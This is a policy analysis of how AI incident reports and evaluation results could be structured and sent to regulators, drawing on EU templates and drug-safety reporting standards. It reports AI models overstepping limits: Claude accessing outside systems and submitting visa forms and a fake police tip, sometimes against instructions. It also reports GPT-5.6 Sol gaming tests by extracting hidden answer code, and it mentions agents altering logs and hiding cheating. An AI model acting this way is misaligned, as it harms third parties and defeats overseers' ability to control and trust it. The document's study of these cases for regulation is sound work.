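The template for general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice. Under that commitment, a developer gives the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The developer also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities.

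The root cause analysis is more detailed than the single text box in the high-risk template. It covers the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. An engineer would learn more from these answers, but they would be harder to analyze statistically because the Code sets no list of permitted values for most of them.

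### Shared, conflicting and missing fields

Two proposals from outside the EU institutions are meant to make records comparable more widely. In 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. That year, Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also set out the key components of a mandatory reporting regime: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context and circumstances.

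| Information | EU high-risk template | Other frameworks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Five fields, including detection and awareness | Code of Practice: start and end of the incident | Shared in part |
| Event | One text box | Code: chain of events. CSET: context and circumstances | Shared, but uncoded |
| Corrective action | Free text | Code: response taken or planned, and advice to authorities | Shared, but uncoded |
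| System | Product name, registration number, software version | Code: the model. CSET: technical data | Conflicting |
| People affected | Estimated number of users | Code: victims or affected group. CSET: affected people and organisations | Conflicting |
| Cause | Free text | OECD: categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error. Code: root cause analysis | Conflicting |
| Severity | No grade | CSET: severity of harm. OECD: separate terms for incidents, serious incidents and hazards | Missing from the template |
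| Near misses | No field | OECD: covered by "hazard". Code: only as patterns connected with a serious incident | Missing from the template |
| An agent's tools, instructions and logs | No field | Code: inputs and evidence of the model's involvement | Mostly missing |

The conflict over how to identify the system is the most awkward for European officials. If a general-purpose model causes a failure in a hiring product, the national authority will learn the product's name and the AI Office will learn the model's name. Without a field that contains both names, someone has to find out from another source that the product runs on that model.

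These differences are typical of the field. Agarwal and Nene (2025) chose incident reporting as a test case in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* because it is much less developed than work on AI fairness. They write that incident reporting lacks legal mandates and standardised taxonomies (agreed systems of categories) in most jurisdictions.

### What can be coded

Dates, roles, report types, version numbers and identifiers are easy to code because each has a limited range of correct answers. Type of harm can be coded if reporters may select more than one. Corrective actions mostly fall into a few groups, such as withdrawing a model, removing its access or warning users, and a short text can supply the details. The chain of events has to stay in free text because investigators want to know its order and circumstances.

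Cause is the hardest field to code. Between April and July 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes this to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic adds that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. One coder could reasonably choose "configuration error", and another "false information in the instructions". If the logs showed that Claude had noticed signs of a real target and carried on, a third could choose "model behaviour". A form that allows only one cause would make a judgement about blame look like a fact, so the field should accept several values, with a text box to explain how they combined.

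*Beyond Predictable Paths* cites VERIS, an existing vocabulary for security incidents, as an example of coded entries, but leaves open which fields should be mandatory. Developers will fill in optional fields unevenly, so officials who combine the data could easily mistake a more thorough reporter for one with more serious failures. A small set of mandatory fields would be more useful for comparison than a long set of optional ones.

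### Why severity scales disagree

The high-risk template has no severity grade. An incident is either serious enough to report or it isn't, and a single death and a thousand deaths go under the same heading. Frameworks that do grade severity reach different results because some count only harm that occurred, while others include harm that could have occurred. Even a scale limited to actual harm requires weighing injuries against financial losses and violations of legal rights, and there is no neutral way to do that.

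The grade also depends on who assigns it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a group of incidents in which its models had used outside websites in unintended ways. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the company's view that they had "minimal real-world impact". In a statement on the disclosure, the White House called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic was judging the consequences and the White House the conduct, so both descriptions could be accurate. On a five-point scale, however, the company might grade the same event a one and the government a three or four.

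Governments would have to agree on these values to use a common scale. They could more easily agree to record the facts each one uses to calculate its own grade: the type of harm, the number of people affected, whether the damage is reversible, whether the agent crossed a security barrier, and what stopped it. This adds four or five fields to the form, but a regulator that changes its scale can regrade old records without asking companies to refile them.

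### Identifiers and versions

Records need a clear rule for what counts as one incident, as well as an identifier. The OECD's entry on the Claude breaches, for example, covers three organisations. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page, which lists incidents involving Anthropic's models, has a numbered incident for just one company, whose domain matched that of a fictional target. Several news reports are attached to that incident. A researcher who combined the two databases without checking for overlap would count that company twice.

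An authority needs one identifier for the event and another for each report about it. The only incident reference number in the high-risk template is the receiving authority's. A provider that has also reported elsewhere enters the other authority's name and the relevant law, but the form has no field for that authority's reference number. Filling in such a field would take the provider a few seconds and save officials from matching the two reports by their descriptions when they later link duplicates.

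Records also need a version history because the facts change. The OECD entry, dated 1 September 2026, mentions three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and then broadened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which are logs of what its models did. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

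A record's change history should include the old value, the new value, the date of the change and the reason for it. If an official only replaced "three" with "four", nobody could later tell whether an analysis that used three was careless or was written before the change. The history also shows how often a company's first reports are incomplete, which helps officials judge its next one.

### What AI agents add

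An ordinary AI system might cause harm with one wrong answer, and a report can quote the question and the answer. An agent reaches a harmful act through many steps, and each step may be unremarkable. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, in which two lead authors drew on the views of 23 experts, calls this sequence the agent's trajectory and lists what a record needs to reconstruct it. The paper's scheme is preliminary and was designed for attacks on agents, but the paper suggests that the agent description could also be used when the agent itself causes the harm, as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

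Several fields in an incident record should come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. A record should list the tools available to the agent and those it used, with the arguments it passed to them and the responses it received. It should also record both the autonomy the design allowed and the agent's effective autonomy. If an agent writes code that exposes private data and an engineer approves it, the agent's effective autonomy was low, even if its design allowed it to publish code alone. A regulator who saw only the design value would blame missing human oversight when the real problem was an inattentive engineer.

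The version field also has to cover more than the main model. An agent may consist of several models, each with its own permissions, such as one that plans the work, others that carry out parts of it and another that checks the output. The paper points out that a failure can arise from the interaction between components even when each one works as intended. If the form had space for only one model name, the reporter would have to single out a component that may have worked correctly.

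The record also covers who or what initiated the act, which may be a person who gave the order, another agent that passed on a task, or an attacker who planted an instruction in a document. The paper recommends recording the full chain of delegation and the identity under which the agent acted, since an agent using an employee's account may have different permissions from one with its own. This field can also determine whether an event counts as a control incident under the federal definition.

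Logs supply the evidence for all of these fields, but they're hard to read and not always reliable. A log may show only that an agent clicked on a certain part of a web page, while the report has to state that the agent pressed the "approve" button. The paper calls this difference the "semantic gap". Agents may also alter logs to hide what they have done, so a record should state whether the agent could write to its own log.

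The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the paper warns that this may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. The paper also distinguishes between the evidence that a company must preserve and the smaller part that belongs in its report to the authority.

### The visa forms as a record

The record below covers Anthropic's accidental visa applications, the first case for the White House's Super Intelligence Force, with the details an outsider can fill in. It combines headings from the high-risk template with some of the agent fields. It only illustrates the format, since nothing published suggests that the event was reportable under European law.

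| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Incident identifier | | Not public |
| Event type | Unauthorised form submission | Coder's judgement |
| First and last submission | August 2025 and May 2026, or May 2026 and August 2026 | Disputed |
| Detection | Late September 2026 | Published, for the whole group of incidents |
| Notice to authorities | 8 October 2026 (State Department); 9 October 2026 (task force) | Published |
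| Submitter | Developer | Published |
| Stage | Internal testing | Published |
| Model and version | A Claude "testing model" | Version not public |
| System affected | Public visa application form, US State Department | Published |
| Number of submissions | 20 | Published |
| Outcome | Applications incomplete, none processed, no system breached | Published |
| Harm category | No specific EU category fits | Coder's judgement |
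| Instructions to the agent | | Not public |
| Tools available and used | | Not public |
| Who or what initiated the act | | Not public |
| Autonomy, by design and in effect | | Not public |
| Logs | | Not public |
| Cause | | Not public |
| Corrective action | Live internet access switched off in all internal evaluations | Published |

Published accounts disagree on the dates to enter in the record. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts the single application in May 2026 and the other 19 in August 2026. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, relying on Axios, gives the months without a year, which may explain the confusion.

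The first applications went unnoticed for about 13 months if the earlier date is right, and for a little over four if the later one is. With the earlier date, a six-month minimum for keeping logs would have expired in February 2026, before Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July. The record should hold both dates, each with its source, until Anthropic or the State Department confirms which is right.

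A careful coder would leave the cause field empty for the visa case rather than fill it in from Anthropic's own report. PJ Media relates one of the report's examples, in which a model could not use the dummy version of a government form, found the real website and submitted the form there. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article that relays The Washington Post, describes an agent that submitted a federal form although its instructions told it not to. Either might be the visa case, but neither account names the agency.

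Whether an agent broke an explicit instruction would matter to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. After the false murder tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A developer could fix that by writing better instructions. An agent that submits a form against an explicit instruction needs a technical barrier, because the instruction has already failed. Records of the two events could have identical entries for harm, outcome and event type, and differ only in the instructions field.

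Empty fields need a code as well. Anthropic withheld the agency's name from its public report, at the request of some of the affected parties according to NDTV Profit, and to protect possible vulnerabilities according to the Vietnamese article. Anthropic presumably knows the model's version but has not published it. The full EU template has a field for a batch number, which would not exist. If a database leaves all three blank, an official cannot tell which of them to ask about, so the schema should have separate values for "unknown", "withheld" and "not applicable".

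### A conversion that loses information

Authorities that use different schemas can still combine their records if someone writes a conversion table between the schemas. For example, the AI Office could use one to send its records to a national authority that stores everything in the high-risk template's categories.

| Category in the Code of Practice | Category in the high-risk template | What the conversion loses |
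|---|---|---|
| Death | Death | Nothing |
| Serious harm to health | Harm to a person's health | Nothing, since only serious harm is reportable |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management, or of its operation | Nothing, but an official must read the text to choose |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | All other reportable incidents | The fact that it was a breach |

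The last row shows the damaging conversion. If the AI Office sends ten records, of which six are cybersecurity breaches and four are deaths, the national authority will store four deaths and six "other" incidents. Those six might include the theft of a model's weights and an agent's intrusion into a hospital network, stored alongside any unrelated events the authority had already filed as "other". Nobody could convert them back from the category alone, because it doesn't record what each one was, but an official could reread the free text if the sender had included it.

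A durable solution to this mismatch is to store the original code next to the converted one, with the name and version of the schema it came from. The national authority would then have "other" for its own statistics and "serious cybersecurity breach, Code of Practice, 2025" for anyone who later needs to know what happened. Adding a ninth category for cybersecurity breaches to the template would also fix this mismatch, but another could appear when either schema changed, and the template's version number, 1.0.0, suggests that changes are expected.

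## Why evaluation results are harder to combine than incidents

Officials can count incidents even when the records lose detail in conversion, because two separate break-ins by AI agents are still two break-ins. They can't usefully add up evaluation scores. If one developer reports that its model scored 60% on a hacking test and another reports 80%, even the average is meaningful only if both developers ran the same test in the same way. A score depends on the test, the software that runs it and the skill of the testers, as well as on the model.

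### What authorities already receive

The European AI Office gets the most detailed submissions. Developers that have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* give the Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release a model with systemic risk. The report includes every evaluation result relevant to understanding those risks, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and how the scores compare across model versions and test settings. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed.

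The Code lists what a Model Report must contain but provides no schema for it, and developers can choose how to express their estimates of risk. One might write "moderate", while another gives a range of probabilities and a range of losses in euros. An official can put these estimates side by side but can't average them.

Some Model Reports will also lack results from outside testers. The Code normally requires independent external evaluations, but it exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are no higher than the old model's, allowing for a small margin. This check works only if the developer tests both models under the same conditions, because weaker test software could lower the new model's score.

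California's Office of Emergency Services receives much less, because large developers' quarterly summaries of internal-use risk may contain no test scores at all.

Developers publish system cards, also called model cards, when they release a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports little consistency in the details these cards give about evaluations. Many omit how the developer ran the tests or how the results affected its judgement of the danger. Some give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

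### What has to accompany a score

Comparing two evaluation scores requires at least eight facts about each. Some of the examples below come from McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. The others come from *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared format for evaluation results and a public database built with it.

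| Fact to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developers sometimes test an early version that is weaker than the one they release |
| Safeguards on or off | Refusals can hide ability. The reverse also happens: OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests |
| Test version | Two runs of one data-matching test used different questions because the processing software had changed the order of the rows |
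| Scoring rule | Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 on a word-prediction test with the error averaged per token (a word or piece of a word) and 8.79 with the same error averaged per word |
| Software around the model | LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, under different test software |
| Effort to draw out ability | Better prompts or access to tools can raise a model's score to that of a much larger model |
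| Number of runs | A single run may be unusually good or bad |
| Uncertainty | Readers can't tell a real difference between two models from chance |

The scoring rule also has to specify whether higher or lower scores are better. Batzner and colleagues point out that 0.31 is a good score on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding test.

Most published results lack some of these facts. In the database that Batzner and colleagues built, 98% of rows have no usable entry for the service that ran the model. On average across the 31 reporting formats they found, each weighted equally, 23% of rows state the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) and 30% state the sample size.

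### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, published three very different estimates of the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

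METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
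|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon considerably. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time and its time horizon is probably below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably above eight hours. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the model has three successes in six, which puts the horizon at about eight hours.

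Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Using other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, it still concluded that Sol's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. A database that stored only "11.3 hours" would therefore omit METR's warning and the basis for its conclusion.

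The choice of rule also affects how Sol ranks against other models. At 11.3 hours, Transformer places it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would appear far ahead of both, but that comparison would use a lenient rule for Sol and METR's strict rule for the other two.

A regulator could ask testers to report the number of cheating attempts alongside the score, but it should be wary of ranking developers by that number. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It also warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection. A falling count could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

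### Two scores on one benchmark

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, ran the model with two different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a test. In the Standard harness, the model has to choose what to carry forward in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

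ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning efforts ("max" and "high", respectively) as well as different harnesses. At "high" in both harnesses, the gap is 45.1 percentage points instead of 37.2. A record that named the harness but not the reasoning effort would therefore be incomplete. Changing the reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three in the other.

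Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Regulators need both kinds of information. The Code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities favour the Provider Adapter approach, because they require testers to match the software and tools that customers are expected to use, as well as the skills of likely attackers. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but tests of hacking or weapons knowledge involve the same choice.

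According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports soon mixed the two kinds of score. They compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. With both models on the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra was 54.9 points instead of 92.1.

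OpenAI had already raised the issue in July, in a post titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its harness also preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the set-up that produces higher scores, but the effect is large enough that a regulator would need to know about it regardless of who reported it.

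### Formats for evaluation results

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, is a checklist for a written report. A reader gives a full point, half a point or nothing for each of its 28 criteria. The criteria cover most of the facts in the list above, along with others such as how human experts performed on the same test and whether the developer decided before or after the test which scores would count as worrying. Developers can leave dangerous details out of the public report if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

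A STREAM grade measures only how well a developer reports its evaluations. A report can get full marks for describing a poor test clearly, so a regulator should not use the grade to judge whether a model is safe. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Outside researchers did the grading, so it does not show that developers have adopted the standard.

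Inspect AI, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, records each evaluation in a machine-readable log. Other frameworks' logs use incompatible formats, so Batzner and colleagues wrote software that converts logs from Inspect and two other widely used frameworks into their Every Eval Ever format. A developer that already uses Inspect could produce a standard record without retyping anything, but the conversion can't recover details missing from the original log.

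A record in this format covers who produced the result, which model they tested, the settings and the scores. An optional file holds the model's answers to individual questions. The format distinguishes a developer's own tests from an independent party's. Contributors can't overwrite a record once the database has accepted it. If two results conflict, as with the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both, along with the details that might explain the difference.

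METR's main result for GPT-5.6 Sol might look like this in a minimal record for a regulator, which adds a few fields to those in Every Eval Ever:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Version and safeguards | METR had the final version and a "railfree" one; its post does not state which produced the score |
| Evaluator | METR, third party |
| Developer's rights over the text | OpenAI had to review and approve the post |
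| Test and version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Software around the model | METR's ReAct agent harness |
| Effort to draw out ability | Not described |
| Scoring rule | Cheating counts as failure |
| Unit and direction | Hours; higher means more capable |
| Score | 11.3 |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval, 5 to 40 |
| Number of runs | Not stated |
| Other results | 71 hours with cheating discarded; over 270 with cheating counted as success |
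| Evaluator's judgement | Not a robust measurement |

The field for the developer's rights is needed because "third party" can suggest more independence than the evaluator had. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

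Sample size is just as important. One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives the accuracy of Grok-2-1212 on GAIA, a test of AI agents, as 0.0385. A model would get that score with one success in 26 tasks or ten in 260. With 26 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, but with 260 tasks the range would narrow to about 2% to 7%. An official who saw only the score would not know which range applied.

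The format has spread quickly since its launch in February 2026, as the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes. By 4 May the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Other software projects have also begun to use the format, including an AI project for the Drupal web publishing system, according to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*.

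However, most of these are not the results that a safety regulator needs. About 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. Batzner and colleagues' breakdown by source organisation attributes 108 runs to Google DeepMind and does not list OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the 25 most common benchmarks tests for weapons knowledge or hacking. The database is good evidence that a shared format can hold results from many sources, but developers have not yet shown that they would use one to report results to an authority, and no authority appears to require one.

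Officials could make more comparisons if they had results for individual questions. Suppose company A's model answers questions 1 to 100 and company B's answers questions 51 to 150. A's model gets 70 right and B's gets 60, but on the 50 questions they share, A's gets 30 right and B's gets 35. Officials could see that B's model did better on the shared questions only if they had each model's result on each question.

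*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should routinely publish item-level data, and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items. The five random samples in an EU Model Report are too few for item-level comparison, although the AI Office could request more. Publishing questions that contain dangerous information would be a bad idea, so a regulator would need a secure way to receive them.

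### Pooling companies' forecasts

The Code also requires developers to forecast their own progress. They divide each major risk into tiers of dangerous ability and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and developers must explain their assumptions. They may also take into account aggregate forecasts produced with other companies. One proposal in the taskforce for the Code's signatories would pool forecasts anonymously, so that companies could learn what the industry expects without revealing their own plans to competitors.

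Suppose five companies each forecast when their own models will first be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack without human help. The figures below are invented.

| Company | Months until crossing is as likely as not | Chance of crossing within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 80% |
| B | 9 | 60% |
| C | 12 | 50% |
| D | 18 | 30% |
| E | 48 | 5% |

The median, or middle, forecast is 12 months. The middle three forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, and the full range is 4 to 48. The mean is 18.2 months, but it depends heavily on company E. If E had answered 120 months instead of 48, the mean would be 32.6 months and the median would still be 12. The median therefore better summarizes what a typical company expects.

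A regulator preparing for the first such model needs to know how soon any of the five companies might cross. If company A is right about its own model, the first crossing could come in about four months. The median chance of crossing within a year is 50%, but the chance that at least one company will cross is at least 80%, because A alone has an 80% chance. If the companies' chances were independent, it would be about 97%. They probably aren't, since companies use similar methods and hardware, so the chance is likely between 80% and 97%. Publishing only the median and the spread would leave out this range.

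But publishing the earliest forecast could undermine the anonymity, because with only five companies, readers might guess that the most optimistic forecast came from the company with the strongest models. Even an average can reveal an individual answer. Suppose a sixth company joined and the others kept their forecasts. If the mean rose from 18.2 to 20.17 months, anyone could calculate that the newcomer had answered 30 (6 × 20.17 − 5 × 18.2).

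The AI Office could get this information without an anonymous pool, because the Code already gives it unredacted access to each company's safety framework, which contains these forecasts, within five business days of the company's final approval. It could calculate the earliest date itself and later check each company's forecasts against what happened. Anonymity would mainly protect companies from one another and from the public.

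The harder problem is that each company defines its own tiers. If company A's next tier means a model can help a beginner exploit a known software flaw, and company E's means a model can run an entire attack alone, the median forecast of 12 months doesn't predict when either will happen. The signatories would first have to agree on one event to forecast, preferably one that a named test could confirm under stated conditions.

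### When to combine and when to line up

Officials can safely combine results when testers have run the same model version on the same test, with the same safeguards, scoring rule, software and effort. Extra runs then make the estimate more precise. If a developer records 150 successes in 300 attempts and an outside tester records 40 in 100, the combined rate is 190 in 400, or 47.5%. Averaging the two percentages would give 45%, because it would give the 100 attempts as much weight as the 300.

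They also have to check that the results come from separate runs. The developer might report the same 300 attempts in both its system card and its Model Report. If an official entered both, the combined rate would change only slightly, to 48.6%, but the margin of error would shrink by about a quarter without any new testing. Batzner and colleagues give every run its own identifier, but they leave recognising duplicates to whoever analyses the data.

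Where any of the conditions differ, officials should list the results in a table with the conditions beside them. Averaging Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% would give 81.3%, which describes neither harness. For decisions about danger, the higher figure often deserves more attention than the average because, as McCaslin and colleagues observe, even one dangerous answer about chemical or biological weapons could have serious consequences. But maximum scores are also hard to compare across companies, because a tester who makes more attempts is more likely to get an unusually high score. The record therefore has to state the number of attempts.

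Results from different tests are the least suitable to combine. If one company's model scores 55% on its own virology test and another's scores 70% on a different one, the second company may have written easier questions. An official learns more by comparing each model's score with that of human experts on the same test, provided the two groups of experts had similar qualifications.

Regulators could make more results comparable by asking each developer for two scores on selected tests, one from a shared set-up and one from the developer's best set-up. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds on its leaderboard, labelled separately. The developer would have to pay for two sets of runs, which cost about $26,000 and $19,000 for Astra at its best-scoring settings. Tests graded by human experts would cost more to repeat. The shared set-up would also go out of date as developers found better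 ways to draw out their models' abilities. A regulator should therefore use the shared set-up's score to compare companies and the developer's best score to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

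## How a report travels from developer to regulator

After a developer fills in an incident record or writes up its evaluations, it has to send them to the right authority. Today a person does this by uploading a document, completing a form or contacting an agency. Most drug companies' computers instead send safety reports directly to regulators' computers, in a format both sides agreed on in advance.

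### The channels in use

| Channel | Sender | Contents | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU SEND | Developers of general-purpose models | Serious incident reports, safety frameworks, Model Reports | Documents, including completed templates |
| California's incident mechanism | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | A few fields, mostly free text |
| California's confidential mechanism | Large developers | Summaries of internal-use risk | Documents |
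| New York's registration portal | Large developers | Details of the company | Structured data |
| NIST and NSA centres | Developers, voluntarily | Control incidents and near misses | Written accounts |

Developers of general-purpose models must use EU SEND, a secure platform for exchanging files, to send the AI Office their AI Act documents. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers also use the platform to notify the Office that a model has reached the systemic-risk level and to ask it to reassess that status. Those that have not signed the Code of Practice use it to explain how they intend to comply with the Act.

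EU SEND keeps files confidential, confirms who sent them and protects them from alteration. But it delivers documents, and officials then have to code their contents by hand. The AI Office receives incident reports and evaluation reports through the same channel, so if each incident report included the reference number of the latest Model Report, an official could go straight from a failure to the tests that might have predicted it.

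California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to ask for four things: the date of the incident, whether it was associated with internal use of a model, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a short, plain description. The Office can easily store the first two as data. The list doesn't include the model's name or the type of harm, so unless the Office adds fields for them, officials will have to look for that information in the description.

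New York's registration portal collects information about companies, not incidents. Officials can use it to see which developers must file reports, and ask questions if one never does. For an incident, the RAISE Act requires little more than a date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain statement.

The federal government has contact points for AI incidents but no common reporting form. The October 2026 key practices describe what a useful voluntary report covers, but they are closer to writing advice than to a schema. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing feed could pass on the network address a rogue agent attacked from, but it has no obvious place for the agent's instructions or its autonomy.

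### What an automated feed does

When a drug company learns that a patient may have had a harmful reaction to one of its products, it sends the regulator an individual case safety report. The report follows E2B(R3), a message standard that regulators and drug companies agreed on through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Each message is an XML file, a text file that labels each piece of information so the receiving computer can find the date of the reaction without anyone reading the file. The message has coded fields for the drug, the reaction and the outcome, and room for a free-text account of the case. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) receives these messages in a database called EudraVigilance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own adverse event system.

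Before accepting a company's reports, EMA registers the company and, if it uses its own software, tests that software with trial messages. The reports then arrive through a secure gateway that confirms which registered organisation sent them. An AI authority could build a similar list of senders from registrations like New York's. It would need another route for members of the public, who have no software to test.

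The receiving computer then checks the message against the schema. A date field must contain a date, and a coded field must contain one of the permitted codes. The computer also applies rules about how fields relate to one another. An AI incident record with a start date of 13 April and an end date of 9 April would pass the first check, because both dates are real, but it should fail the second. E2B(R3) also allows senders to mark certain empty fields as unknown, not applicable or masked, where "masked" means that the sender has the information but is withholding it. Those codes would explain most of the blanks in the visa record.

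One message can carry many reports, and EudraVigilance accepts or rejects each of them separately. If a company sends 50 reports and three contain errors, the system stores the other 47 and returns an acknowledgement that lists the result for every report and the reason for each rejection. The company corrects and resends the three, and keeps the acknowledgement as proof of what it filed and when.

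Automatic rejection could make developers miss the shortest AI reporting deadlines. A developer might report a disruption of critical infrastructure 47 hours after learning of it, one hour before the EU limit, and have the report rejected an hour later because of a mistyped date. An authority could avoid this by accepting a first warning that contains only the sender, the system involved and a phone number, and applying the full checks from the second report onwards.

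Later reports about an incident have to go into the same record as the first. Every drug safety case has a worldwide unique identifier, and each new version repeats it, so the receiving system adds the new information to the existing case instead of opening another. The sender can mark a version as an amendment, which corrects an earlier one, or as a nullification, which withdraws the case. Under the Code of Practice, an AI incident that remains unresolved for six months will produce at least six updates. When these arrive as documents, an official has to match each one to the first report.

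The last step is sending each report to the right regulator. Since November 2017, drug companies have sent their European reports only to EudraVigilance, which forwards each one to the authority of the country where the reaction occurred. Before then, companies also had to report to national authorities. An AI regulator would need a more complicated rule, because an agent may run on servers in one country, belong to a company in a second and do damage in a third.

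None of these steps tests whether a report is true. A record that lists zero people affected will pass every check even if the real number is 4,000.

### How long adoption took

ICH first agreed on the E2B standard in 1997 and completed the third version, R3, in November 2012. EMA's upgraded database began to accept R3 five years later, and the agency made the format compulsory in June 2022. The FDA began to accept it in January 2024, more than 11 years after ICH completed it. Both agencies already had an earlier version in use and decades of experience collecting the reports. AI authorities have neither, so a common message format by the end of the decade would be fast by comparison.

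Drug regulators persisted with standard data formats because they receive so many reports. EudraVigilance handled about 1.8 million reports in 2020 and about 3.5 million in 2021, when Europe was vaccinating against COVID-19. The FDA receives more than two million a year. If an official took ten minutes to copy each report into a database, two million reports a year would take about 190 full-time staff.

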